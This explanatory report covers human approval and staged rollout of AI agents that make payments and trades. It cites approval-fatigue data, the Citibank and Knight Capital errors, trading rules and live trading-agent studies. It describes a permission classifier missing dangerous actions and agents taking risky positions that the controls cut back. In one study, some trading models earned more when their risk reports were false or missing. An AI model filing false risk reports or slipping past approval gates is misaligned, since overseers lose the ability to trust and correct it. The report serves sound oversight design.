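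**Approval fatigue** sets in when people receive so many requests that they stop reading them closely. The approval rate is the figure most often given as evidence. Claude Code's users accepted 93 percent of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to the company's August 2026 post. A high approval rate doesn't show carelessness by itself, because most requests are harmless. A clerk who made no mistakes would approve 99 percent of the manufacturer's payments, because 792 of the 800 are good.

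A fall in the catch rate is better evidence. Anthropic's testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been hastier to begin with, which could explain part of the fall. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Almost half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the true figures are probably worse.

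Many users eventually turn off approval requests. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for the newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. That can work for code, because a programmer can usually restore the previous version, but it works less well for payments.

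Switching off approval has caused losses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In another 31, the user was asked for approval but could not tell what would happen, because the request showed a command without its effect on the files.

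A visible failure seems to restore attention, but only briefly. In the coding study, some tasks had a defect that made the automatic checks fail. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 that came after one correct task in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that test cases could be useful. The manufacturer could add a few known errors to the clerk's queue each week and set the executor to ignore them. This would keep the clerk alert and measure the catch rate, which the company otherwise has to guess.

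### Reviewing only the risky payments

Suppose the clerk reviews all 800 payments in one long run at the end of the month. The clerk catches 80 percent of the bad payments among the first 100 and, as attention falls, only 20 percent among the other 700. On average, the first 100 contain one bad payment and the rest contain seven:

caught = (1 × 0.80) + (7 × 0.20) = 2.2

The other 5.8 go out. Suppose instead that the gate selects the 100 riskiest payments, such as those to new suppliers or for unusual amounts, and releases the rest without review. If six of the eight bad payments are among those 100, the clerk catches 6 × 0.80 = 4.8 and only 3.2 go out. The clerk can also spend longer on each payment, since reviewing 100 at five minutes each would take just over 8 hours, while reviewing the full run at one minute each takes more than 13.

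Selective review does better whenever:

share of bad payments selected × catch rate on selected payments > catch rate when reviewing everything

In this example the right-hand side is 2.2 ÷ 8, or 27.5 percent, so the gate needs to select only three of the eight bad payments to do slightly better than reviewing everything. If it selected payments at random, it would pick one of the eight on average, and reviewing everything would be better. Reviewing everything would also be better if the clerk's attention never fell, because the clerk would catch 6.4 of the eight.

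The case for selective review thus depends on how well the selection works. Anthropic's automatic check, a classifier built on a language model, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in its study. Human testers caught six of the 116 that it allowed. If they had also reviewed every command, the share of dangerous commands blocked would have risen from 89.0 to only 89.6 percent.

Those commands were obviously dangerous, however, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the classifier missed 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. The user is the best judge of what they agreed to. Anthropic advised against using the classifier in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

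Both kinds of review, as the manufacturer runs them, would fail on the payment for the valves, because neither the gate nor the clerk had information about the leak. The purchasing manager was the useful approver for that payment because they knew about the leak.

### Two errors at Citibank

Banks had people check one another's payments long before they had AI agents, and two errors at Citibank show how several people can miss the same mistake.

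In August 2020, Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest, but sent them about $900 million. A maker, a checker and a final approver had handled the payment. According to the 2021 findings of Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the resulting lawsuit in New York, staff had entered the payment as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan, intending to divert the principal to an internal account. The bank's manual required them to fill in three fields to do this. The maker filled in one, and the checker and the approver both believed that was enough.

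The software then warned that money would leave the bank but did not give the amount, so nobody saw a line stating that $900 million was about to go to the lenders. The warning matched what the staff believed, because they expected the interest to leave the bank.

Three independent reviewers who each caught 80 percent of errors would together miss 0.8 percent of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). At Citibank, all three reviewers misunderstood the software in the same way, so the second and third reviews added almost nothing. Some lenders kept about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they could. An appeals court overturned his decision in September 2022 (*2nd Circ gives Citi win in 500m Revlon wire transfer fight*, 2022, copy from the law firm Mayer Brown). The appeal concerned who was entitled to the money, so it does not change the account of how the bank lost it.

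The second error was larger but cost nothing. Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, described it in the Financial Times, using an internal account and people familiar with the event. In March 2024, a sanctions check held up four transactions worth $280 in total for a customer's account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system, so the technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete, and in April the bank credited the account with $81 trillion.

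A second official checked the entry before the bank processed it and also missed the error. The Financial Times does not describe what that official's screen showed. A third employee found the error 90 minutes after the credit appeared, through a problem with the bank's account balances. This employee was looking at the transaction's effect on the accounts rather than the entry that the first two had handled. The bank reversed the credit several hours later.

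No money left Citigroup. According to *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025), the bank said that a payment of that size could not have gone through and that other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. A gate could have blocked the entry earlier by comparing it with the four original transactions, as the manufacturer's gate compares an invoice with its order.

### What an approver needs to see

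The people who missed these two errors either lacked a clear statement of the result or did not take it in. The approval request should therefore state what the executor will do, in text the gate generates from the proposal itself. For invoice 2093, it could read, "Pay €980.00 to the German supplier's account on file for 20 valves." The agent's explanation should come second, if at all. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a set of design rules for the software around an agent, likewise puts the system's warning above the agent's description, because an agent can give a reassuring reason for a dangerous command.

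The request should also show the current state, taken from the company's records rather than the agent's account of them. Just as the participant who ordered the pizza needed to see the cart, the clerk needs to see the order, earlier payments to the supplier, the resulting account balance, and whether the warehouse has accepted the goods. Seeing an empty warehouse entry might have prompted the clerk to phone the purchasing manager about the valves.

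Approvers need enough time to use this information. A clerk who has ten seconds for each payment will mostly not read an extra screen of details. Approvers also need a real option to refuse. A clerk who hears complaints about every late payment but never about a wrong approval has a strong reason to click yes. Silence should not count as consent, and *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* requires that the system never answer a request automatically while it is running. Salerno and colleagues add that people should be able to indicate whether they are refusing one action or the agent's whole approach. Otherwise, the agent may propose a slightly different version of the same bad idea.

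Researchers have not shown that these conditions together raise the catch rate for payments. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display that organised information better for people, but accuracy hardly changed. Better information probably helps most when it contains a fact that contradicts the proposal, as the number of items in the cart would have done.

### Whether people should approve every step

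Approving every step takes time, and each needless request makes the approver less likely to read the next one. It can also lead managers to loosen other controls in the false belief that a person is checking everything. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that working with agents gradually weakens people's ability to oversee them, as developers learn to rely on shortcuts such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan.

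An agent can instead ask for approval less often and about larger decisions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes a mode in which Claude Code presents its whole plan for the user to edit or reject before it starts. Users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of single requests. This suggests they think harder about plans, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with. The clerk could approve the week's payment run in the same way. An unexpected total would stand out, but one wrong account number among 200 would be easy to miss, so the gate would still have to check each line.

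Another option is to confine the agent to a **sandbox**, a closed environment where its actions cannot affect anything outside, and let it work there without asking for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84 percent. An invoice agent could read, search and draft freely in a sandbox, but its payments have to take effect outside the sandbox.

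Defenders of approval reply that it also assigns responsibility. When a clerk signs for a payment, the company, its auditors and the supplier all know whom to ask. Mills says human reviewers can add accountability as well as judgement, but warns that oversight weakens when reviewers are overloaded, poorly informed or too trusting. People who expect to answer for a decision may also read more carefully, though none of these experiments tested that.

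This is a good reason to have a named person behind every payment, but a weaker reason to have that person approve each one. If the clerk has ten seconds per payment and cannot see whether the goods arrived, the signature mainly determines who gets the blame. Citibank could identify all three people who had handled the Revlon payment, yet Gandel and Franklin report that the error led to large fines for the bank and the removal of its chief executive. The bank's leadership was held responsible for the system in which the three had worked.

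The manufacturer can divide responsibility in a similar way. The finance director signs the mandate and is responsible for every payment the gate releases automatically, including the loss if the limits were too generous. The clerk signs only for payments the gate escalates. The clerk has the records on screen and can hold any of these payments until someone has phoned the warehouse.

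## How a staged rollout is designed and judged

Before letting the invoice agent pay suppliers without the clerk, the finance director needs evidence that it is ready, and a good demonstration on a few dozen invoices is weak evidence. The usual approach is to give the agent more freedom in stages, so that its record at each stage justifies the risk of the next. Simple arithmetic shows that a clean record proves less than most people would guess.

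### Six stages

The company first runs the agent on last year's 10,000 invoices and compares its proposals with the payments staff made. This costs little, and the company can repeat it for every new version of the agent. The comparison will expose misreadings like the German comma, but not errors that staff also made, because it treats their payments as correct.

Tests on past data are more likely to mislead in trading. A language model's training data may include accounts of a market crash, so the model can appear to predict a crash it was trained on. A test that includes only companies still listed today leaves out those that went bankrupt. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 trading agents that researchers had tested in simulated or live markets. Only 50 of the studies reported properly separating earlier data from later data, 48 reported controlling for companies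 that had disappeared, and 47 reported trading costs. Some of the others may have taken these precautions without reporting them.

The next stage is shadow mode, in which the agent reads today's invoices while the clerks go on paying them. Ideally the clerks don't see the agent's proposals, so that their decisions remain an independent comparison. Live data includes problems that a tidy archive leaves out, such as a purchase order entered two days late or an hour when the records system is down. But the agent never faces the results of its own actions. If it proposes a payment on Monday and the clerk makes that payment on Thursday, the agent may propose it again on Tuesday and Wednesday, and nobody can tell whether it would have paid three times if its payments had been live.

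In a sandbox with a simulated bank, the agent's payments take effect, so the company can make the bank lose a reply and see whether the system pays twice. It can also run adversarial tests, since a successful attack loses no real money. Paper trading serves the same purpose for trading agents, but simulated orders usually don't move prices as real ones do. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) introduces a testbed called TradeArena that charges commissions, delays orders, rejects some and fills others only in part. Xue also runs the same agent with ideal execution to measure how much of its apparent success depends on overly favorable assumptions.

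Human-gated live use is the first test of the executor against the real bank. The company should score each proposal as the agent made it, before any correction, because otherwise a poor agent with a careful clerk looks just like a good agent. Even so, this stage can't show how the system performs when nobody is checking.

The gate then releases small payments without a clerk's approval, say up to 500 euros each and 5,000 euros a day, which limits the loss over three days to 15,000 euros. The company learns whether anyone notices errors in these payments. It learns little about large invoices, which are often more complicated, or about attacks, because a thief has little reason to target an agent that can pay only 500 euros at a time. UK financial firms can run live trials with support from their regulator, the FCA, through its AI Live Testing.

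The last stage, wider limits, is open-ended. The director raises one limit at a time so that the cause is clear if errors increase. Each time a limit is raised, a new trial begins on larger payments. The table gives illustrative criteria for the invoice agent. A "serious error" here means a proposal that would have sent money to the wrong account, in the wrong amount or twice.

| Stage | Move up when | Move back when |
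|---|---|---|
| Past data | The agent handles last year's known problem invoices correctly | A new version fails cases that the old one passed |
| Shadow mode | 300 proposals contain no serious error | The agent disagrees with the clerks far more often than it did on past data |
| Sandbox | No planted fault leads to a wrong payment, and the off-switch works | Any shutdown drill fails |
| Human-gated | 3,000 proposals contain no serious error, and the clerk catches most planted ones | Three serious errors occur in a month |
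| Small limits | Staff find planted errors within three days, and the accounts match the bank's records | Three serious errors occur in a month, or any payment bypasses the gate |
| Wider limits | The agent has a clean record on payments close to the current limit | As for small limits, or one loss exceeds an agreed sum |

### What a clean run proves

The figures of 300 and 3,000 come from a short calculation. Suppose the agent gets each payment wrong with probability p, and one payment's outcome does not affect another's. The chance of n payments without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

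(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean payments, the company can put an upper limit of about 1 percent on the failure rate. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean payments, which at 40 a day is 75 working days, or nearly four months. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about three years.

The company has to fix n in advance. If it instead waits for 300 clean payments in a row and restarts the count after every failure, an agent that gets one payment in 100 wrong will eventually pass, after about 1,900 payments on average, or ten weeks' work. Failures should stay in the count. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the company would need roughly 4,700 payments to support a rate of 0.1 percent. Even this is slightly lenient, because the second chance raises a bad agent's odds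 of passing from 5 to nearly 8 percent.

"Clean" also means only that nobody found an error. If reviewers catch a share c of the errors, the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3/(n × c)

If reviewers catch 80 percent of errors, 3,000 clean payments support a maximum error rate of 0.125 percent. If they catch only 39 percent, as programmers did with silent defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, that maximum rises to 0.26 percent. Some errors also surface late. If a supplier takes a month to complain about a missing payment, the last month's 800 payments can't count yet, so reaching 3,000 takes five months instead of four.

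### Where the arithmetic is too optimistic

The bound applies to how often the agent fails, but a company also cares how much each failure costs. Suppose only 30 of the 3,000 payments were for more than 20,000 euros. For payments of that size n is 30, so the failure rate could be as high as 10 percent. An error that occurs once in 10,000 payments has a 74 percent chance of never appearing in a trial of 3,000, and it could empty the account. No realistic trial can rule out such an error, so the caps have to stay no matter how many payments the agent makes without failing.

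The trial also has to resemble the conditions the agent will face later. A trial that runs from April to July includes no year-end invoices. Markets change more abruptly, and an agent that has traded through six calm months has not been tested in a crash, however many trades it has made.

A model update raises a similar problem. If the company's supplier replaces the language model every two months, each version makes about 1,600 payments, and the bound never falls below about 0.19 percent. Running the new version on past invoices recovers some of the lost evidence, but only for invoices like those in the archive. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, recommends that firms consider retesting after they retrain a model, replace a data feed or change a risk limit. It also notes that many small adjustments can add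 up to a material change that nobody has tested.

Dependence between trials can do the most damage. Suppose the 300 clean payments went to ten suppliers, each of which sent 30 invoices in the same layout. If the agent reads a given layout either always correctly or always wrongly, the company has run only ten trials, and the upper bound is 26 percent instead of 1. Most cases lie somewhere between. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as:

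n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of invoices per supplier and r is the correlation between failures on invoices from the same supplier. If m is 30, even an r of 0.1 means the 300 payments give only as much information as about 77 independent ones, and the bound is 3.9 percent. The director would learn more from 300 invoices from 300 different suppliers, if the company had that many suppliers.

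### Knight Capital, August 2012

A staged rollout can still miss the case that matters most. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million after a faulty software update. This account follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

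Knight's order router split each customer's order, the parent, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. Knight was adding code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would begin on 1 August. A flag on an order would activate the new code. The same flag had once activated an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the software that counted completed shares to determine when Power Peg should stop, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

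From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight, and no procedure required a second person to check. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer received the count. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own.

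Knight installed the software on its servers in stages, but all of them were exposed to orders from the exchange's programme at once, when it began on 1 August. The earlier days therefore gave no evidence of how each server would handle those orders. Successful orders on the other seven servers, however many, would not have shown whether the eighth worked. Sending one small order through every server under a tight limit would have been a far better trial.

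Knight's staff had chances to notice the problem. From 8:01 that morning, Knight's system sent employees 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up, but their monitoring tool displayed no limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. The technology team then tried to repair the system while it was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

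The SEC concluded that double-checking the installation could have averted the whole episode. That was the easiest missing safeguard to add, but it would have caught only this kind of mistake. An automatic limit would have stopped the orders whatever their cause. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the router. If the position grew at a steady pace, it passed $2 million within the first second.

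Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but the router created new orders after the last adequate check. Knight therefore lacked complete mediation of the orders it sent to the market. Comparing the number of orders leaving the router with the number entering it would have exposed the fault almost immediately.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend drill, generated live prices from it on Monday morning, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised the company for fixing only the exact problem each time, without asking whether it could stop erroneous orders in general.

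### The rules for automated trading

Knight broke the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). The rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Their systems must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, fall outside sensible prices or sizes, or look like duplicates. The broker must keep the financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot loosen them. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight's chief executive had certified that the firm had "processes" for complying, but the SEC did not accept this as a statement that the controls complied.

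Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. The rule was still in the federal government's online regulations, eCFR's *General Rules and Regulations, Securities Exchange Act of 1934*, as of 8 July 2026. Compliance is still patchy. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, which summarizes the latest annual report from the body that oversees American brokers, lists unreasonable capital and credit limits among that report's findings.

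The American rule concentrates on the gate. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) also covers the path to live trading:

- **Before launch:** the firm tests the algorithm in an environment separate from live trading, and a person chosen by senior management authorises its release. The firm must first set limits on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the positions and the number of trading venues.
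- **During trading:** automatic controls block orders with unusual prices or sizes. After a set number of repeated executions, the system switches itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. Both the trader and an independent risk team watch the activity, with alerts within five seconds.
- **In an emergency:** the firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately.
- **Before a material change:** a designated person reviews the proposed change, and the firm keeps a record of who made it and who approved it.

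The limit on repeated executions addresses Knight's fault most directly. Alerts alone would have been less effective, because Knight lost an average of about $850,000 every five seconds. Cancelling unexecuted orders would have helped little with the millions of trades that had already gone through.

These rules will apply to many trading agents from the first human-gated order. According to ESMA's briefing, a system that sets an order's price, timing or quantity counts as algorithmic trading even if a trader authorises every order. A system that only points out an opportunity does not count, provided the execution isn't algorithmic either.

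The briefing, which is not binding, also says that traders must not be able to override a limit alone or get around it by splitting a blocked order. Firms should check the parent order, each child order and the running total of the child orders, partly to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop. Fourteen years after Knight, ESMA still found that firms' practices on these controls diverged and were "not always robust". The UK has its own version of the regulation, and Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that a review of ten trading firms there also found weaknesses in testing and deployment.

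Neither rule covers the manufacturer, because it is not a broker or an investment firm, but it could copy most of the controls. It would still have to decide what evidence justifies promotion. The EU regulation requires cautious limits and closer monitoring when an algorithm goes live, but its article on controlled deployment does not specify how long the limits should last or what record would justify raising them.

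### Why profit is a poor test

A trading agent's profit over a short trial is mostly noise, though firms will be tempted to promote agents on that basis because it is such an obvious score. Suppose an agent's strategy earns 5 percent a year on average, with typical yearly swings of 10 percent around that average. It has about a 60 percent chance of showing a profit after three months, compared with 50 percent, before costs, for a worthless strategy. If a firm tries ten worthless agents and promotes any that makes money four quarters in a row, it has a 48 percent chance of promoting at least one.

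Judging an agent by profit can also reward the behaviour that the limits should prevent. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 euros on 99 days out of 100 and loses 200,000 on the remaining day. It loses about 1,000 euros a day on average, but it has a 55 percent chance of finishing a 60-day trial without a losing day and making 60,000 euros.

The gate also makes profit harder to interpret, because both the agent and the gate affect it. Xue points out that a return curve cannot show whether the agent repeatedly proposed risky positions that the risk controls cut back. In one of Xue's experiments, language models divided a portfolio among 51 American shares. They gave plausible reasons for each company but put too much into shares that tend to rise and fall together, and the risk controls reduced those positions. If a firm relaxed the limits because returns were good, it would remove part of what had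 produced them. Some models in Xue's tests earned more over a short period when their risk reports were false or missing, but did worse on other checks of their behaviour.

### Measures that fit better

A firm learns more from what the agent tried to do, so it should first count attempted limit breaches, which are the proposals per thousand that the gate refused or reduced. These cause no loss at the time, but they indicate what the agent would do with wider limits. Someone has to sort the refusals by cause, because a refusal may also mean that the policy is wrong. If the gate keeps refusing good invoices because of a 3 percent delivery charge, the firm shouldn't demote the agent.

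Staff running the rollout should count two kinds of override separately. The first is when people reject or correct the agent's proposals. If this becomes less common, the agent may have improved or the clerk may have stopped reading, and planting errors to see whether the clerk catches them can show which. The second is when people push through something the gate refused. The EU regulation allows this only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk team has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. If staff do it every week, they are no longer working within the written limits.

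Time to detection runs from the first wrong action until someone recognises it, and recovery time runs from then until the company has stopped the agent and corrected the records. If the agent makes no mistakes during its trial, the company can measure neither, so it has to run drills. It could send a false invoice that leads to a payment into another of its own accounts, then time how long staff take to notice. At Knight, a drill might have revealed that nobody read the emails or had clear guidance on when to disconnect the router.

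Loss per incident is the amount the company fails to recover. The director should look at both the average loss and the largest, and compare the largest with the caps. If an error ran until it hit the daily cap, the staff did not catch it, and the company should not raise that cap just because it could afford the loss.

These measures can also trigger a demotion, if the threshold is high enough that bad luck alone rarely reaches it. An agent that makes 800 payments a month with a failure rate of 0.1 percent averages 0.8 errors a month. It has about a 5 percent chance of making three or more in a given month, so a circuit breaker set at three would demote a sound agent roughly once in 21 months. If the failure rate rose to 1 percent, the circuit breaker would demote the agent within a month 99 times out of 100, provided that staff found the errors.

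A needless demotion gives the clerk a few weeks of extra approvals, whereas a needless promotion can do as much harm as the new limits allow. So it makes sense for software to demote the agent at once and for only a person to promote it. The EU's rule on repeated executions already works this way. The system disables itself and stays off until a designated employee turns it back on.

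## What live trading agents did under fixed limits

Several teams have published records of AI agents that traded at live market prices for weeks under limits written in code. Many of the agents traded with simulated money, and nearly all the teams studied systems they had built. The limits mostly held, but many agents lost money on trades that broke no rule. Some of the most serious gaps in protection appeared when a setting or a fault left a limit switched off.

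### Who checks what in AllPath

*AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) gives the fullest description of a single agent. Since August 2026, the agent has managed a personal portfolio of US shares and options at live prices with simulated money. Zhang, the first author, is its only operator. A second account tracks Zhang's real holdings but never sends orders, much like shadow mode.

Each investment strategy is a file with four parts. The thesis explains why to hold the shares. The rules are exact instructions, such as to sell everything if the price drops below $170. The authorization determines how much the software may do without asking, and the status determines whether the software monitors the strategy.

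Ordinary code compares the rules with market prices every 15 to 60 minutes. When a price meets a rule's condition, the code notifies Zhang, queues an order for approval or sends the order at once, depending on the authorization. Zhang can also ask the language model in a chat to propose an order or a change of strategy. The model reviews the day's trading every night, in at most 12 rounds of tool use, and may propose changes to its own strategies. It cannot approve a proposal or send an order directly in either role.

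| Action | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|
| An order that needs approval | Code, then the human |
| An order from a fully automatic rule | Code |
| A change of strategy proposed in chat | Code, then the human |
| A change of strategy from the nightly review | Code, then the human at first; later code alone |
| The day's trading and the state of each strategy | The agent, in its nightly review |
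| Starting or pausing a strategy | The human, who has to confirm twice |
| Risk caps, passwords and choice of model | The human |

The code caps the value of each order and the number of trades per day, with further caps for options. It never blocks an order to close an option position for being too large, because that could trap someone in a losing position.

A change of strategy has to meet three conditions. The current file must still be identical, byte for byte, to the one the agent started from, the new version must have a higher version number, and otherwise only the thesis and the rules may differ. The agent can therefore tighten a stop-loss, a rule that sells when the price falls to a set level, but it cannot change the authorization or the status, so it cannot give itself permission to trade automatically or switch off the monitoring of a strategy.

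This is looser than Lee and Lee's principle that an agent may draft rules but never put them into force. If a strategy already trades automatically and changes no longer need approval, a rule the agent adds at night can trigger share purchases the next day, limited only by the risk caps.

### Human approval, then automatic changes

From 11 to 27 August, every change waited for Zhang. The nightly review proposed six, of which Zhang approved four and vetoed two.

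One approved change repaired a limit that had never worked. A rule was meant to allow more purchases of Nvidia shares only while they made up less than 12 percent of the portfolio. The file expressed weights as decimals, but the limit was entered as 12, which made it 1,200 percent. The code accepted the rule because 12 is a valid number. The agent noticed the error and proposed corrected limits.

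In both vetoed changes, the agent proposed buying more chip shares near the current price, after a rally had pushed it above the planned buying prices. The agent gave coherent reasons and broke no rule. Zhang vetoed the changes in the belief that chip shares move in cycles and would become cheaper again. The agent lacked this view of the market, and the vetoes are not evidence that the view was right.

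The median approval decision took 8.8 hours, and the longest took more than three days because it spanned a weekend. Decisions on orders that needed approval were quicker, but the orders could still miss their intended price. The agent recorded delays of roughly 20 to 120 minutes on volatile shares in a note saved to its memory. One sale that should have happened above $1,050 went through at $1,038.

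On the evening of 27 August, Zhang switched one setting so that changes from the nightly review took effect within about two minutes if they passed the code's checks. Over the next five weeks, the agent made 56 changes this way, and the checks rejected none. Changes proposed in chat still needed Zhang's approval. Of these 57 changes, Zhang approved 53 and rejected one, and newer drafts replaced the other three.

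The absence of rejections is weak evidence of how the agent would behave over a longer period. By the 3/n rule, 56 proposals without a violation are consistent with a violation rate as high as one in 19. The code checked only the form of the changes, so the absence of rejections doesn't show whether they were wise.

Zhang's later decisions are more informative. The agent added 19 rules on its own, and Zhang removed 11 of them through the chat, a median of eight days after they were added. Four of the 11 were the same rule for selling options, which the agent added to four strategies on one night, so there were fewer than 11 separate decisions. Zhang may also have been reorganising the strategy for other reasons, so a removal does not prove that a rule was bad.

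Even so, eight days is a long time for an unreviewed rule to stay in force. The worst-loss calculation for the British subsidiary's invoice agent was based on staff stopping it within three days. At £10,000 a day, eight days would raise the maximum loss from £30,000 to £80,000.

AllPath cannot show whether approving changes in advance is safer than reviewing them afterwards. It had one operator, who was also one of the paper's authors and recorded the reason for the vetoes about two weeks after the second one. The money was not real, and someone with savings at stake might have reviewed the new rules sooner. The two periods also came one after the other, in different markets, with no random assignment. Tossing a coin each night to decide whether changes needed approval would have given a much better comparison with little extra effort. A circuit breaker designed to restore human approval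 after a large enough loss never tripped, so it remains untested.

### Stop-losses that were not running

AllPath's most instructive failure involved no bad decision by the agent. For several days, all four live strategies had the status "draft", though every screen displayed them as normal. The monitoring code checks only active strategies, so it skipped these four, and their stop-losses would not have sold anything if prices had collapsed.

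Zhang found the problem by hand and added a permanent "not monitored" label to any strategy the code is not monitoring. A gate could not have caught this, because a gate checks proposals and a stop-loss that isn't running never produces one. The frozen status field did not help either, because it prevents the agent from switching monitoring on as well as off. Catching a silent failure requires a check for missing activity, such as an alarm that goes off if the code has not evaluated a strategy in the past hour.

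In another failure, AllPath's journal listed trades that had never happened. AllPath sent option orders while the market was closed, and the broker's system returned a success code but no order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted, which used up five rules that could each fire only once, without making a trade. Zhang noticed the error while reading the journal.

A commercial system had a similar gap while trading real money. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,627 completed trades by four agents that belong to the researchers' company, Hygentra. From 13 to 25 August 2026, during a move to new infrastructure, a configuration flag disabled the software that carried out stop-losses. Hygentra had begun sending real orders on 21 July, so the outage covered about a third of the 38 days of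 real trading in the study. Bitcoin's two largest daily moves since the agents started trading in February, both above 7 percent, came on 19 and 21 August.

### Two fleets with sliders and caps

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) provide a much larger record in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, a study of two systems their own laboratory had built. In one, DX Terminal Pro, 3,505 users each put real ether into a vault, and an agent traded it for 21 days in February and March 2026. The agents could buy only 12 memecoins, tokens that people trade mainly for speculation. Users could change settings, write instructions and withdraw unspent ether, but they could not choose individual purchases.

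The second system, DXAP, had 500 to 599 agents over its lifetime, with about 100 active at once. The record covers June to August 2026. Most accounts were paper accounts that started with $10,000, though six of the 19 users also traded real money.

An earlier paper by the same team, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), describes which of Terminal Pro's limits were enforced in code. The software refused trades above the user's maximum size, trades in unlisted tokens, and trades where the price had slipped too far. The agent's credentials let it swap tokens but not withdraw funds or change settings. Of the trades that passed these checks and were submitted, 99.9 percent settled.

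Users also had five sliders, each set from 1 to 5, for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding time and diversification. On screen these looked much like the limits, but the software only added them to the agent's prompt as text. The agent could therefore make trades larger than the trade-size slider suggested, but not larger than the maximum trade size.

### Settings against written instructions

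The team's tests before launch showed that such guidance can be fragile. One version of the prompt gave target percentages for how often an agent should hold back from trading. Agents at the highest activity setting then traded on 8.3 percent of occasions, less than the 10.7 percent at the middle setting. Removing the targets restored the intended order. The guidance's position in the prompt also mattered, whereas a cap in code works the same way wherever it appears in the program. When the team moved one sentence about fees from the eighth paragraph to the first, the share of the agents' reasoning records that mentioned fees rose from 3 to 74 percent.

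By the time users put in real ether, the sliders worked in the intended direction. Agents traded on 2.8 percent of occasions at the lowest activity setting and 16.8 percent at the highest. Cases were harder when a user chose a low setting and then wrote instructions that demanded frequent trading.

Barton and colleagues report that when the slider and the text instructions conflicted, agents in Terminal Pro mostly followed the slider. At the lowest setting, agents with insistent instructions traded on 3.95 percent of occasions, compared with 1.51 percent for agents without them, but both rates were far below the rate at the highest setting. In DXAP, agents routinely followed the text and traded much more often than the slider indicated.

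The contrast is less clear than it sounds. In Terminal Pro, the instructions were still associated with 2.6 times as much trading, and according to the team's earlier paper, the prompt ranked high-priority instructions above the sliders. Barton and colleagues do not report the size of the effect for DXAP. When sliders and instructions both reach the agent as text, neither enforces a limit. A user who wants at most three trades a day needs code that counts them, like AllPath's daily cap.

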